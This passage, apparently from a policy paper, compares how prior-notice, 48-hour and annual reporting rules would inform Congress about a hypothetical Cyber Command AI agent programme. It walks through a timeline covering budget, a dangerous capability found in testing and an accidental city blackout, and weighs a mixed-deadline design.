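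The table compares three rules. Under the prior notice rule, Cyber Command tells the defence committees before it starts the programme, before training begins and before the first use. Under the 48-hour rule, it tells them within two days of using the agent or discovering an accident, but does not report preparations. Under the annual rule, it sends a report each January, beginning in 2029.

| Month | Event | With prior notice | With 48-hour notice | With annual reports |
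|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cyber Command approves the programme | Members know the plan and can oppose it or its later funding | Members know nothing | Members know nothing |
| 6 | Training starts | They can press for a delay or safeguards | Nothing | Nothing |
| 12 | Training continues | No new notice | Nothing | They learn of the programme and can press to stop training or prevent use |
| 14 | Testers find the dangerous capability | No new notice yet | Nothing | No new report |
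| 15 | First use | They hear beforehand and can press to stop it | They learn of the programme after the attack and can oppose further use | No new report |
| 18 | The city loses power | No notice, because nobody planned the accident | They hear within two days and can press to switch the agent off | No new report |
| 24 | Second annual report | No new notice | No new notice | They learn of the capability, the attack and the accident together |

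The rules differ most in what they let members do about money. Congress would normally settle the budget for the year starting on 1 October 2028 in the months before, though it often finishes late. Cyber Command would have spent $200 million by 1 October, so members who had heard about the programme in January could try to cut the remaining $200 million through the ordinary budget.

Members who relied on the first annual report would hear about the programme in January 2029, when Cyber Command had spent $320 million of its $400 million and already had the rest. Until the next budget year started in October 2029, three months after the city lost power, they could stop the programme only by persuading officials or passing a special law, which the President could veto. Members with 48-hour notice would be worse off, because Cyber Command would have spent all $400 million before they heard anything.

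An annual report gives members earlier news of the programme than a 48-hour deadline does, because the deadline starts only when Cyber Command uses the agent. The annual report does well here partly by luck. If it were due each June instead, members would learn of the plan in month 5 but not of the accident until month 29.

Prior notice performs best up to the first attack, but it has two gaps. When testers found that the agent could shut down power stations, members would not automatically be told. They would learn of it before the first use only if the law required the notice to include test results. They also would not have to be told about the accident, because accidents can only be reported afterwards.

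The people involved would also change, since a new Congress would meet on 3 January 2029 and a new presidential term would begin on 20 January. Some members who heard about the programme in 2028 might have left, and a different administration might decide how to use the agent. Patell and Guest, writing about how to reassure rivals, warn that a government's intentions can change as its personnel change or as new power comes within reach. The same could happen inside a programme, so a promise made to Congress in 2028 would be a poor guide to officials' plans in 2029.

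The example also shows how the complicity problem could arise. If members quietly accepted an agent designed to break into military networks, officials might claim after the blackout that Congress had known about the programme for 18 months. The claim would be true, but members would have accepted a much less dangerous version of the programme.

### Different clocks for different stages

Congress could combine these rules by requiring prior notice of decisions that officials plan and fast notice of discoveries and accidents. Here is one possible version, applied to the same programme.

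| Stage | Clock | When members hear | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme starts | 30 days before work begins | 1 January 2028, if work waits until 31 January | A month's delay, and more people know |
| Testers find a dangerous capability | 7 days after the result | By 8 March 2029 | Officials have a reason to test late |
| First planned use | 15 days before, or 48 hours after in an emergency | By 17 March 2029 | Officials may call too many uses emergencies |
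| Accident | 48 hours after discovery | By 3 July 2029, if staff notice at once | The first report may be wrong |

Members would then hear about the dangerous capability more than three weeks before the first attack. They might ask Cyber Command to remove it, or to keep the agent off any network connected to a power station. They might not persuade anyone, but they would be discussing the agent that actually existed.

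Senator Gillibrand's bill comes fairly close to this design, since it combines notice before deployment with deadlines for reporting incidents. Malik and colleagues propose early notice and a review that ministers can postpone. Their scheme protects secrecy during an operation but makes the complicity problem worse, because members could know for months that an agent was at work without being able to investigate it.

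The mixed design in the table would also create a lot of paperwork. Each programme would produce at least three or four notices in two years. If the government had 50 such programmes, Congress would receive up to 200 notices, or about two a week. If agencies also sent a quarterly update on each programme, the total would rise to about six a week. A committee's professional staff could probably manage this, but eight party and committee leaders working without staff could not. The notices would be of little use unless Congress let cleared experts read them.

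Each extra stage would also give officials another definition to argue about, such as what counts as an emergency. Congress could require agencies to publish how often they used the emergency exception each year, which would reveal very little about any operation. If agencies used it 40 times out of 45, it would have become their normal practice.

A President could still claim constitutional authority to miss a fixed deadline, but it would at least be clear when he had missed it. With a phrase like "in a timely fashion", it is unclear when notice is late.

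The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress can leave more to the President's judgement when the two branches trust each other, and may want tighter and more precise rules when they don't. By that standard, the dispute over Trump's November order is a reason to set fixed deadlines. But the same lack of trust makes deadlines harder to enact, because Trump could veto a separate bill. Congress would have a better chance by putting them in the yearly defence bill, which presidents are usually reluctant to veto. Trump did veto that bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him.
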